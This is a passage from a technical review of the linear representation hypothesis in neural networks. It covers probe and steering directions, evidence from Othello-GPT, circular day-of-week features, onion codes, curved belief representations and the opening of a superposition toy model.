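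The two kinds of vector can differ much more than this. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which every feature's probe is almost perpendicular to its own representation vector, while all the representation vectors point in nearly the same direction. This requires long vectors. If no vector is longer than about 1 and the probes read the features accurately, each probe has to line up with its representation vector, and the vectors for different features have to be nearly perpendicular. A feature can thus have one direction for detecting it and another for writing it. This helps explain sparse autoencoders, which use separate sets of weights for these two jobs and have left researchers wondering which set gives the feature's true direction.

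Linear representation doesn't guarantee linear accessibility. If we add a third feature to the example, with the representation vector (0, 1), a perfect probe for "cat" would have to be perpendicular to both (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). In two dimensions, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both. If only one feature is active at a time, a nonlinear procedure can still identify it from the direction of the activation. Garg and colleagues prove that requiring linear access increases the number of dimensions needed.

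Accessibility doesn't guarantee representation either. If a layer stores a single feature z as the activation (z, z²), the probe (1, 0) recovers z exactly. But the activations lie on a parabola, so they are not multiples of any fixed vector.

### Reading, steering and output directions

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) connects three things that researchers had meant by a linear representation of a concept such as gender. The first is that the vector from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the vector from "man" to "woman". The second is that a linear probe can read the concept from the activation, and the third is that adding a vector to the activation can change the concept.

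Park and colleagues' account covers the model's final step. The model turns a context x into a vector λ(x), and the unembedding has a vector γ(y) for each token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). Park and colleagues define a concept by counterfactual pairs, which are outputs that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen". Gender has a direction in output space if γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and the differences for all other gender pairs are positive multiples of one vector, γ_G.

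The link to reading takes one line of algebra. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" cancels everything the two have in common, so

log [P(queen)/P(king)] = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α·λ·γ_G,

where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. The output direction γ_G therefore works as a probe. In one respect it is better than a trained probe. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe trained to read gender might partly read language, but γ_G would not.

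Steering needs a vector to add to λ. Park and colleagues compare contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," which should differ only in the odds for gender. If the differences in λ between such contexts are all positive multiples of a vector λ_G, then adding λ_G raises the odds of "queen" over "king". It does not change the odds of "King" over "king", because λ_G is perpendicular to the output direction of capitalisation. The same holds for any concept that is causally separable from gender, meaning that the two can vary freely. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, since a word can't make both changes at once.

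The arrangement is the same as in the cat and happy example, with the output direction γ_G acting as a probe vector and λ_G as a representation vector.

### The causal inner product

Training a model doesn't determine which concept directions are perpendicular, although researchers often say that unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions. Suppose two concepts have the output directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Doubling the first coordinate of every token vector and halving the first coordinate of every context vector leaves each product λ·γ unchanged, so the probabilities and the training loss also stay the same. But the output directions become (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0.6 instead of 0.

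The angle between two vectors depends on the inner product, a rule for multiplying them to get a number. The dot product is one such rule. Others have the form uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as one that makes the output directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular. They prove that, if there are enough separable concepts to span the space, multiplying a concept's output direction by that inner product's M gives its steering direction.

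The probes from the first example, (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), illustrate this if we treat them as the output directions of two separable concepts. Their ordinary dot product is about −0.94, but their new inner product is 0 if M has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Multiplying the probes by M gives that example's representation vectors, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8).

Because nobody can list all of a real model's concepts and solve for M, Park and colleagues assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. For example, learning that a randomly chosen word is French reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Under this assumption, the inverse of the token vectors' covariance matrix is one candidate for M. The assumption leaves one free number per dimension, and they had no principle for choosing these numbers. With this M, most pairs of the 27 concepts they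 examined in Llama 2 were nearly perpendicular.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same perpendicularity appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. Lee and colleagues note that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway, and that rescaling by the covariance can produce the effect without any causal separability. The result therefore gives the theory little support because, in Meehl's terms, it would not have been a very strange coincidence if the theory were false.

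The method also needs a pair of single-token opposites for each concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs, and that one pair can stand for several concepts. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal.

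The choice of inner product also matters in ordinary interpretability work. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, observe that probes and steering vectors respond differently to a change of coordinates. If a matrix T transforms every activation, a steering vector v becomes Tv, but a probe w must become (T⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same readings. A high cosine similarity between a probe and a steering vector therefore means little unless the inner product used to compute it is justified. Yao and colleagues also discuss a study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues, which used one vector in two ways. The effect of adding the vector to activations depends on its length, while the effect of removing the activations' component along it depends only on its direction. Both interventions worked, but they support different claims about what "the refusal direction"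 is.

### Weak and strong versions

The claims so far concern one concept at a time. Lee and colleagues adopt Smith's 2024 distinction between a weak hypothesis, that some of the features a network uses are directions, and a strong hypothesis, that all of them are.

The weak version, that some features are directions, is hard to refute because finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't contradict it. It is also not very informative, since one good example is enough to make it true. A single counterexample would refute the strong version, that all features are directions.

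Most research needs a version of the hypothesis between the weakest and the strongest. Steering a model's sentiment requires only that sentiment be a direction, while breaking whole activations into interpretable parts with a sparse autoencoder requires that most of what the activations contain be represented as directions. Lee and colleagues found that a large share of the papers that mention the hypothesis assume it to justify a linear method. Evidence about a different feature or layer may not support that method.

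In its strongest form, the claim is also that the network computes with these directions. A successful probe can't establish this, because an activation might contain information that no later layer uses. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish between forming a linear representation and using it. To test whether the network uses a representation, researchers have to change the activation and check whether the output changes as expected from the feature's role.

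### The efficiency argument

Elhage and colleagues argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that linear representations suit the way networks compute. A neuron that matches its input against a template produces a larger value when the match is closer. A neuron in the next layer starts by taking the dot product of its input and its weights, so it can pick out a linearly represented feature in one step. Giving features separate directions may also help a network generalise, because what it learns about one feature can carry over to new combinations of features.

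Reading a feature from a nonlinear code can take an extra layer of computation. Suppose a feature is on when exactly one of two coordinates is 1, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) mean "on" while (0, 0) and (1, 1) mean "off". A linear probe with weights (p, q) outputs p and q for the "on" cases and 0 and p + q for the "off" cases. Both pairs have the same average, so no threshold can separate them. An extra layer of two neurons can separate them, since ReLU(x + y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1) equals 1 for the "on" cases and 0 for the "off" cases.

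That is a real disadvantage, but not a prohibitive one in a model with dozens of layers. The argument, which Elhage and colleagues offered as an intuition, gives a reason to expect many linear features, especially ones that the next layer needs immediately. It gives no reason to expect that all features are linear.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) makes the bolder claim that the architecture makes linear structure necessary. It proves that any feature read through a linear map, such as an attention head's OV circuit or the unembedding, must occupy a subspace that is the same in every context. But the paper's definition of a "communicable" feature already requires that a linear map can recover the feature, so the theorem comes close to restating its premise. The theorem also doesn't show that the features a model needs are communicable in this sense.

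Their experiment is more informative. They trained a small transformer to divide modulo 97, with a nonlinear network in place of the usual linear unembedding. The model reached about 95 per cent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20 per cent. In some runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the probe then succeeded too. Evidently a model doesn't need a linear code when a nonlinear component reads its activations. An ordinary transformer has a linear unembedding, but the MLP layer in each block is nonlinear and may also be able to read nonlinear codes.

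### Derivations from next-token prediction

Other researchers have tried to derive linearity from the training objective. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) assumes that text comes from a set of hidden yes-or-no concepts, that the context fixes some of them, and that the next token reveals the values of all of them. The paper gives two arguments that the output differences for a concept are parallel.

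One argument uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. Suppose that the log-odds of female to male are the same for every pair of words in every context that leaves gender open. Then λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) equals λ·(γ(woman) − γ(man)) for every such context, so the two differences can disagree only in directions orthogonal to λ for all of these contexts. Independent concepts satisfy the assumption of constant log-odds, but real text often doesn't. For example, a text about nursing and one about mining can both leave a person's gender open and still suggest different odds.

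The other argument relies on gradient descent. Take a context λ₁ that settles the gender as female and a context λ₀ that settles it as male. For a pair of words with the output difference Δ, Jiang and colleagues study the loss

exp(−λ₁·Δ) + exp(λ₀·Δ).

The loss keeps falling as Δ grows in a direction that separates the two contexts. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent on such a loss converges to the direction that separates them by the widest margin. The two contexts are the same for every pair of words, so every Δ ends up pointing the same way. This proof assumes that the context vectors are fixed and covers only a simplified part of next-token prediction. If the context vectors are also trained, and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the output and steering directions also align.

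Simulations suggest that the result doesn't depend on all these simplifications. Jiang and colleagues trained models on 3 to 7 concepts with randomly chosen dependencies, and the average cosine similarity between a concept's difference vectors was about 0.97 or higher.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, allow concepts with more than two values and any pattern of dependence. They derive that

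λ(x) ≈ A·[log p(c | x)] + b,

where the bracket lists the log-probability of every possible combination c of concept values, given the context. If two contexts differ in a single yes-or-no concept, and each context nearly determines all the concepts, then the difference between their vectors lies along one direction for that concept.

The theorem assumes that the model has learned the true next-token probabilities and that the token vectors differ from one another in enough independent ways to span the whole space. The second assumption is easy to meet with a large vocabulary. The remaining conditions are more demanding. The context and next token together must almost determine the concepts, yet changing the token must barely change the probabilities of the concepts. The entries of A depend on these changes in probability, so requiring the changes to be small reduces the error but also tends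 to shrink the term that the theorem is about.

The formula is also linear in an unusual set of features. With 30 yes-or-no concepts, the bracket has more than a billion entries, one for each combination of answers. Going from these entries to one direction per concept depends on the extra assumption that the context nearly determines the value of every concept.

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) asked whether linearity could be an accident of one model. They proved that if two models of the same width assign the same probabilities to every next token, and their context and token vectors both span the whole space, an invertible linear map turns one model's vectors into the other's. Certain linear properties therefore hold in all such models or in none. The theorem does not show which is true for a given property, and the probabilities of real models never match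 exactly.

All these derivations apply only to the final layer, where the architecture takes a dot product between context and token. Lee and colleagues report that experiments usually find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers, and they regard this mismatch as an open problem.

### Linear in which features?

Elhage and colleagues concede that whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features". The activation (z, z²) is nonlinear if z is the only feature, but linear if z² counts as a second feature, because it is then a sum of two directions, each scaled by one feature.

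If anything can count as a feature, the hypothesis is empty. For example, if each coordinate of the activation counts as a feature, then A is the identity matrix and f = Az holds for every network, including an untrained one.

Sometimes a new choice of features is a discovery. Researchers who probed a model trained on moves in the board game Othello had limited success reading whether a square held a black or a white piece, but almost complete success reading whether the piece belonged to the current player or the opponent. A piece's colour depends on both its owner and whose turn it is, in the same "exactly one of two" pattern that the linear probe above could not read. Ownership is a natural feature for a player to track, and researchers could have proposed it before looking at the activations.

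The definition of a feature could rule out features invented afterwards to fit the activations. Elhage and colleagues consider three candidates, and each has a different effect on the hypothesis:

- If any function of the input is a feature, no network can make every feature linearly readable. For any 770 texts, there is some way of labelling them yes or no that no linear probe on a 768-dimensional stream can reproduce, whatever the threshold.
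- If features are properties that people can understand, the hypothesis has content, but it leaves out anything a model has found that people have not.
- If features are the properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, the larger network represents them as directions by definition. Whether a smaller one does so remains an open question, but answering it requires knowing what the larger network would contain.

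Lee and colleagues make each claim specific instead of giving a general definition. Before testing, researchers must choose the model, the layer, the feature, the distribution of texts, the error measure and the largest error they will accept. The feature has a linear representation if some linear map, plus a constant, keeps the average error within that limit. A claim that the model uses this representation must also specify an intervention and the change in output that should follow. Yao and colleagues would also require researchers to specify the kind of object, such as a probe or a steering vector, and which changes of coordinates should make no difference.

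The distribution of texts matters because a probe can fit a small sample even if the network doesn't represent the property linearly. In a 768-dimensional residual stream, a linear map plus a constant can usually fit any labels on 769 texts, so only its accuracy on new texts is evidence of a linear representation.

Claims of this form can turn out to be false, but each covers only one feature in one layer of one model. A general principle has to cover features that nobody has examined yet. Researchers could work towards one by listing concepts in advance and predicting what share of them will pass, and at which layers. Many possible results, including 60 per cent, would contradict a prediction that 90 per cent will pass.

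## Evidence for and against linear representation

### Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT, a network trained on Othello moves, at first looked like a counterexample to linear representation. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move turns over the opposing discs it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained the network, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million random games (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). They gave it only lists of moves, and it had to predict the next legal one. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time.

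Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which had a hidden layer, got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong. When the team adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe's output matched a different board, the network's predictions changed to fit that board. The network therefore seemed to represent the board nonlinearly and to use that representation in making its predictions.

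Neel Nanda suspected that the network had a linear code for something simpler. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes neurons that fired on every other move. One responded to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another during odd moves, and to the opposite colours during even moves. This pattern would make sense if the network recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty". In the best layer, these probes classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with 75 per cent for linear probes of colour. The nonlinear probe had probably computed the colours from ownership and whose turn it was.

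One could see this as a successful prediction or as a feature redefined to save the hypothesis. The result was in doubt beforehand. Nanda reports second-hand that Chris Olah predicted the nonlinear probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both studies, expected a truly nonlinear representation. But as Nanda reports it, Olah's prediction didn't specify which features would be linear. If linear probes for ownership had failed too, a defender of the hypothesis could have kept looking for another linear feature. The accuracy of the new probes was therefore only a moderately risky test.

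Still, labelling discs by ownership isn't arbitrary. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player making the move. The new labels also don't make every network look linear, since a linear probe on an untrained network classified only 35 per cent of squares correctly.

In a riskier test, Nanda and colleagues steered the network by adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for one square to its activations. They then compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. In 1,000 test cases, the predictions averaged 0.10 errors when the edit changed a disc's owner, compared with 2.72 with no intervention. They averaged 0.02 errors when it erased a disc. Earlier nonlinear edits had left 0.12 errors, so a successful edit doesn't by itself show that the representation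 is linear. Stronger evidence is that one fixed vector per square worked across games, regardless of the rest of the board. No fixed vector could do the same for colour, because the vector that turns a black disc white has to change sign with every move.

The new coding also led to further discoveries, as Lakatos said a repaired hypothesis should. Some attention heads attend only to one player's moves. The network also has directions for discs that the latest move turned over, and subtracting one of these directions cut the errors on the correspondingly altered board from 1.69 to 0.49. These results don't show that everything in the network is linear, or even that every prediction depends on the board directions. Late in the game, the network often predicts all the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where the probes can read the whole board.

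### Steering language models

Language models have no standard list of concepts to check, so researchers have to choose which ones to test. In a well-known success, the refusal study by Arditi and colleagues, both adding a direction and removing it changed the model's behaviour. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) attempted a more systematic test, using hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics in four models.

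For each level of a hierarchy, the team approximated the model's step from a child (Osaka) to its parent (Japan) with a linear map. Running the map backwards gave a vector for each parent, such as "part of Japan". To steer the model's answer about the Indian city of Silvassa, they subtracted the vector for India and added the one for Japan. They counted the edit as successful if the model then gave Japan a higher probability than India, which it did here. The same method failed to make the model identify LeBron James as a tennis player.

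In Llama 3.1 8B, steering succeeded in 67 per cent of cases for places, 65 per cent for people, 57 per cent for organisations and for organisms, and 35 per cent for research topics. Vectors made by averaging the activations of a parent's children succeeded in 42 per cent of cases for places and between 5 and 18 per cent for the other categories. The test was fairly risky in one respect, because the team fitted the maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. The test was lenient in other respects, because the new answer had only to beat the old one and the team reported the settings that gave each model high scores.

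The study also shows that reading can succeed much more often than steering. On examples that all four models had answered correctly, the vectors identified the right parent for 80 per cent of organisms in Qwen3 14B, but steering with them succeeded only 12 per cent of the time. Maps fitted on one domain could often read parents in another, but steering across domains worked much less well, and almost never for some pairs.

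Steering is also unreliable for many broader behaviours, and even a vector that works on average can have very different effects on different prompts. Researchers usually build these vectors from pairs of examples with and without the behaviour. The vectors work more reliably when the differences within the pairs point in similar directions, and when the two kinds of example are well separated along the vector. This is roughly what we would expect if models represented some behaviours approximately as directions, but not others.

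Steering can also fail when concepts are represented linearly, so a failure to steer is weak evidence against linear representation. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) suggests that the difference between two activations mixes several overlapping concepts, and that the mixture varies from sample to sample. The activation is still a linear sum, but its terms are harder to separate. The method used to extract the steering vector may also cause the failure. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that hundreds of concepts that had seemed impossible to steer became steerable after slight changes to which tokens and layers supplied the vector.

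Successful steering is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many different vectors can have the same effect. If later layers depend only on the first coordinate of an activation, adding (1, 0) or (1, 5) changes the output equally, although their cosine similarity is only 0.2. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* proves that behaviour alone can't determine a unique steering vector. In its experiments, vectors perturbed in orthogonal directions kept 95 to 100 per cent of their effect. Steering can also improve scores for the wrong reason. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) finds that vectors meant to repair a model's reasoning often just push it towards the same label on every question.

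### Days of the week

Some concepts, such as the days of the week, don't fit on a line. Seven days after Monday is Monday again, so seven steps of "one day later" have to add up to zero. If "one day later" were a fixed direction, seven steps along it would end far from the starting point. On a circle, the steps can add up to zero because their direction changes from day to day.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They were looking for irreducibly multidimensional features, those that no rotation or shift of the axes can split into parts that are independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts of a feature, and breeds of dog might be parts that never occur together. The team grouped similar entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary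 and scored each group for irreducibility. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th, and each formed a circle or near-circle in calendar order.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The team moved the model's representation of the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation at that position to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The test could easily have failed, because it discarded everything outside two dimensions. The intervention also worked in the plane they had already found in Mistral with the autoencoder, which makes it less likely that the circle was an artefact of fitting a probe to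 these prompts.

The result refutes the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. It doesn't refute the claim that activations are sums of features. Engels and colleagues propose replacing the single numbers in the sum with short lists:

f = V₁z₁ + V₂z₂ + … ,

where zᵢ might contain the two coordinates of a day on its circle and the matrix Vᵢ places that circle in the activation space. Linear probes can still read both coordinates. Engels and colleagues themselves describe the circles as linear in this sense. They found few other multidimensional features that they could interpret, and were unsure whether this was because such features are rare or because their method missed them.

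Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the circle is continuous, with times of day between the weekdays. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" moved slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much.

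Gupta and colleagues then gave the model prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved its representation of Wednesday halfway to the next or previous day. If the circle also encoded time of day, the predicted hour should have changed considerably, but it changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step outside the plane of the circle, along the difference between "early" and "late" prompts, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So time of day appears to have an ordinary direction of its own.

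They also moved the activation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output changed little near each weekday and rapidly in between, as if there were seven separate states. Part of this pattern came from the scores of the weekday tokens, but a weaker version remained without them. The description with two coordinates explains more simply why moving around the circle also changes the answer to "two days from", though the model could instead have seven one-dimensional features, arranged in a circle because of correlations in the training text.

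### Onion codes

Features represented as circles still have their own small subspaces, but small recurrent networks can represent features without them. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to repeat sequences of up to nine random symbols drawn from a set of 30. A GRU reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a single vector as memory. Even the smallest networks, with 48 numbers in that vector, repeated 95 per cent of the sequences perfectly.

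The team first expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace. They searched for these subspaces, swapped their contents between two sequences, and checked whether the network repeated the expected sequence. This worked only in the largest networks. They next tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols, which worked in the medium-sized networks. In the small networks, they noticed that the gates controlling what enters memory closed gradually, so later symbols entered at a smaller scale. They called this an onion, because one has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

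Decimal numbers work similarly. The digits 3, 7 and 2 can share one dimension as 3 + 0.7 + 0.02 = 3.72. A linear probe can't read the second digit, because the probe's output would rise or fall steadily as the number grows, whereas the second digit goes from 7 in 3.72 to 1 in 4.12. Reading the second digit requires identifying the 3 and subtracting it first.

Csordás and colleagues tested the onion account by changing a symbol at a chosen position. They added the difference between the new symbol's vector and the old one's, scaled for that position. The table shows the percentage of interventions that produced the right sequence for each size of the network's memory.

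| Intervention | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each symbol | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Subspace for each pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The onion intervention also works in large networks that have separate subspaces, so its success doesn't show that a network lacks them. The evidence that the small networks lack them is that the other two methods failed there. The same search for subspaces succeeded in equally small networks trained to copy without feeding their outputs back in, which suggests that the search method didn't cause the failure.

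This is a counterexample to the strong hypothesis that networks store all features in linearly separable form, and allowing multidimensional features doesn't help. But one half of Garg and colleagues' definition still largely holds. If "symbol A in position 3" counts as a feature, its representation vector is A's vector multiplied by the scale for position 3, and the memory is approximately a sum of such vectors. The successful intervention relies on this structure. The other half, linear accessibility, fails because the vectors for one symbol in different positions are all parallel, so no linear probe can tell them apart. The result also comes from tiny recurrent networks with little room to store the sequence. Larger ones learned separate subspaces for the same task, so this is only weak evidence that a transformer with thousands of dimensions would use onion representations.

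### Curved beliefs

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a different problem in a pretrained transformer, Llama 3.2 1B. They gave it long lists of integers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the distribution, so it had in effect estimated the mean and standard deviation. When the team varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the model's activations lay along a curve.

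The usual way to steer the model from a mean of 300 to 500 is to move the activation halfway along the straight line from the average activation for 300 to the average for 700. This moved the mean to 500 but also made the model's predictions much more spread out. Moving along a curve fitted to the activations kept the spread much closer to 100.

The task didn't force the model to use a curve. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log-probability of the number k is

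kμ/σ² − k²/(2σ²),

plus a term that is the same for every k and so makes no difference to the probabilities. If σ is fixed, this is linear in μ. Leaving aside normalisation, the final layer could therefore have represented the mean by moving along a single direction, and the halfway step would then have left the spread unchanged. That made steering at this layer a fair test of the one-direction account, which failed it.

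Linear probes nevertheless told the nine means apart with 87 per cent accuracy in the first layer and 99 per cent in the last. The experiment therefore refutes the claim that the model represents the mean as distance along one direction, but not the claim that linear methods can read the mean. Allowing the feature more dimensions again makes linear representation consistent with the result. But the model's activations have 2,048 dimensions, and any curve fits into a linear subspace that has all of them, so a multidimensional hypothesis is informative only if it limits how many dimensions a feature may use. The claim that the days of the week need only two is strong. It is a much weaker claim that hierarchical concepts fit into the 150 to 250 dimensions that Sakata and colleagues needed, in models with streams of roughly 3,000 to 5,000.

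### A failed test and its suspects

The hardest results to interpret are failures that involve several methods. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tries to make the linear representation hypothesis falsifiable. Shukla argues that if a steering vector represents a concept, then decomposing it with a sparse autoencoder should reveal the concept's latent (an entry in the autoencoder's learned dictionary) more often than chance.

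Shukla tried this in Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model, with 950 concepts, four ways of making steering vectors and five layers. The right latent appeared among the top 20 for at most 0.4 per cent of concepts, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. The vectors trained by gradient descent changed the model's behaviour most, but they were nearly perpendicular to the latents for their concepts.

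The failed prediction shows that at least one of four assumptions is false: that the concept is a direction, that the steering vector captures that direction, that the dictionary contains it, and that the label on the latent is correct. As Duhem argued about experiments in general, the failure doesn't show which assumption is wrong, so the hypothesis could still be true.

The steering vectors are a plausible cause. Many vectors can produce the same behaviour, so training may not find the one that the model itself uses. Garg and colleagues also showed that a feature's reading and writing directions can differ, so a vector that writes a concept need not resemble the latent that detects it. A forum post on *symbol concept dissociation in sae steering* describes a small example. Steering with the latents that tracked a personality value had little effect, while a direction that did change the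 model's behaviour decomposed into almost entirely different latents.

The dictionary may also be at fault. Some of Shukla's concepts came from *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering and concept detection that uses two models from the same Gemma family. *AxBench* found that sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. One of the best detection methods was to take the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, which gives a single direction. This suggests that a linear method could detect many of the concepts that the dictionary handled badly, which is some reason to doubt the dictionary before doubting linearity.

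The labels could also be wrong. A latent described as "legal contracts" might instead respond to numbered clauses. Shukla found that much of the apparent agreement between vectors and latents came from formatting and syntax. Looking for the wrong feature can also make a linear code seem nonlinear, as happened when researchers probed Othello-GPT for colour.

Finally, the concepts may not be directions, though the test's failure is only weak evidence for this. Suppose the test would fail 80 per cent of the time even if the concepts were linear, because of problems with the vectors, dictionary or labels, and 99 per cent of the time if they weren't. Then a failure multiplies the odds against linearity by only about 1.2, whereas a success would have multiplied the odds in favour by 20.

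For a failed test to be stronger evidence against linear representation, researchers have to test its other assumptions separately, as Csordás and colleagues did when they tried their search on networks where it should work. For Shukla's test, researchers could check each label against new text, make several steering vectors for the same concept, and plant a known direction in the activations to see whether the autoencoder recovers it. If all these checks succeeded and the recovery rate stayed near chance, it would be much harder to attribute the failure to the labels, steering vectors, or autoencoder.

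## Superposition: how a layer can store more features than it has dimensions

Superposition means storing more features in a layer than it has dimensions. If features are directions, at most d of them can all be at right angles to one another in a space of d dimensions, so any further feature has to overlap with some of the others. These overlaps cause interference, in which an active feature adds a false signal to the readings of the features it overlaps with. Sparse features, which are inactive on most inputs, seldom interfere with one another because they are seldom active together.

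Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off in their 2022 paper on toy models. Nobody has a list of a real network's true features to check their results against, so they trained tiny networks on features they had made up.

### The toy model

The input is a list x of m feature values. Each value is zero with probability 1 − p, and otherwise a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. A matrix W with d rows and m columns, where d is smaller than m, compresses the list into an activation h = Wx. Column Wᵢ of the matrix is therefore the direction of feature i. The model then tries to recover the list by using the same directions as probes, adding a bias b and applying a ReLU:

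x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ, which is how much feature j adds to the reading of feature i. Ideally this matrix would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, but that would take m dimensions. Training adjusts W and b to make the average of

Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

as small as possible, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

This set-up assumes that features are sparse, that they outnumber the dimensions, and that some matter more than others. Elhage and colleagues defend sparsity by noting that most positions in an image don't contain a dog's head, and most words in a text don't refer to Martin Luther King.

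With five features, two dimensions and p = 1, the trained model stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. At p = 0.2 it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At p = 0.1 it stored all five as a pentagon. In a larger model with 20 features and 5 dimensions, the less important features were the first to share dimensions as p fell.

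### Why the ReLU matters

None of this happens if we remove the ReLU. For a linear model, Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result to show that the loss behaves like

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum is the cost of storing features weakly or not at all, and the second is the cost of interference.

Suppose a layer has one dimension in which to store two equally important features. Dropping the second feature, with W = [1, 0], gives a loss of 1. Storing the two as opposites, with W = [1, −1], gives a loss of 2, all from interference. Storing both at reduced strength, with W = [0.71, −0.71], gives a loss of 0.5 from the reduced strength and 0.5 from interference, for a total of 1, the same as dropping one feature.

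The same is true in general. When all features are equally important, the loss equals the sum of (1 − λ)² over the m eigenvalues λ of WᵀW. W has only d rows, so at least m − d of these eigenvalues are zero, and each zero adds 1 to the loss. A linear model can distribute this loss differently among the features, but it can't reduce the total below m − d. When importance varies, a linear model does best by keeping the d most important features.

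The ReLU makes some of the interference harmless. If W = [1, −1] and only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, then h = 1 and the linear model outputs (1, −1). The ReLU turns this into (1, 0), which is correct. More generally, when a single feature is active, the ReLU removes all negative interference, and a negative bias can push small positive interference below zero so that the ReLU removes it too. As p falls, inputs with two or more active features become rare, so the errors they cause matter less.

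*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which both features are either on or off. The best linear reading of either feature explains only half of its variance, however rare the features are. But the ReLU reading explains a share of 1 − p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that each feature is on. At p = 0.01, that share is 99 per cent.

### Two features in one dimension

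The two-feature case is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose again that both features are equally important, and that each is active with probability p and, when active, takes a random value between 0 and 1.

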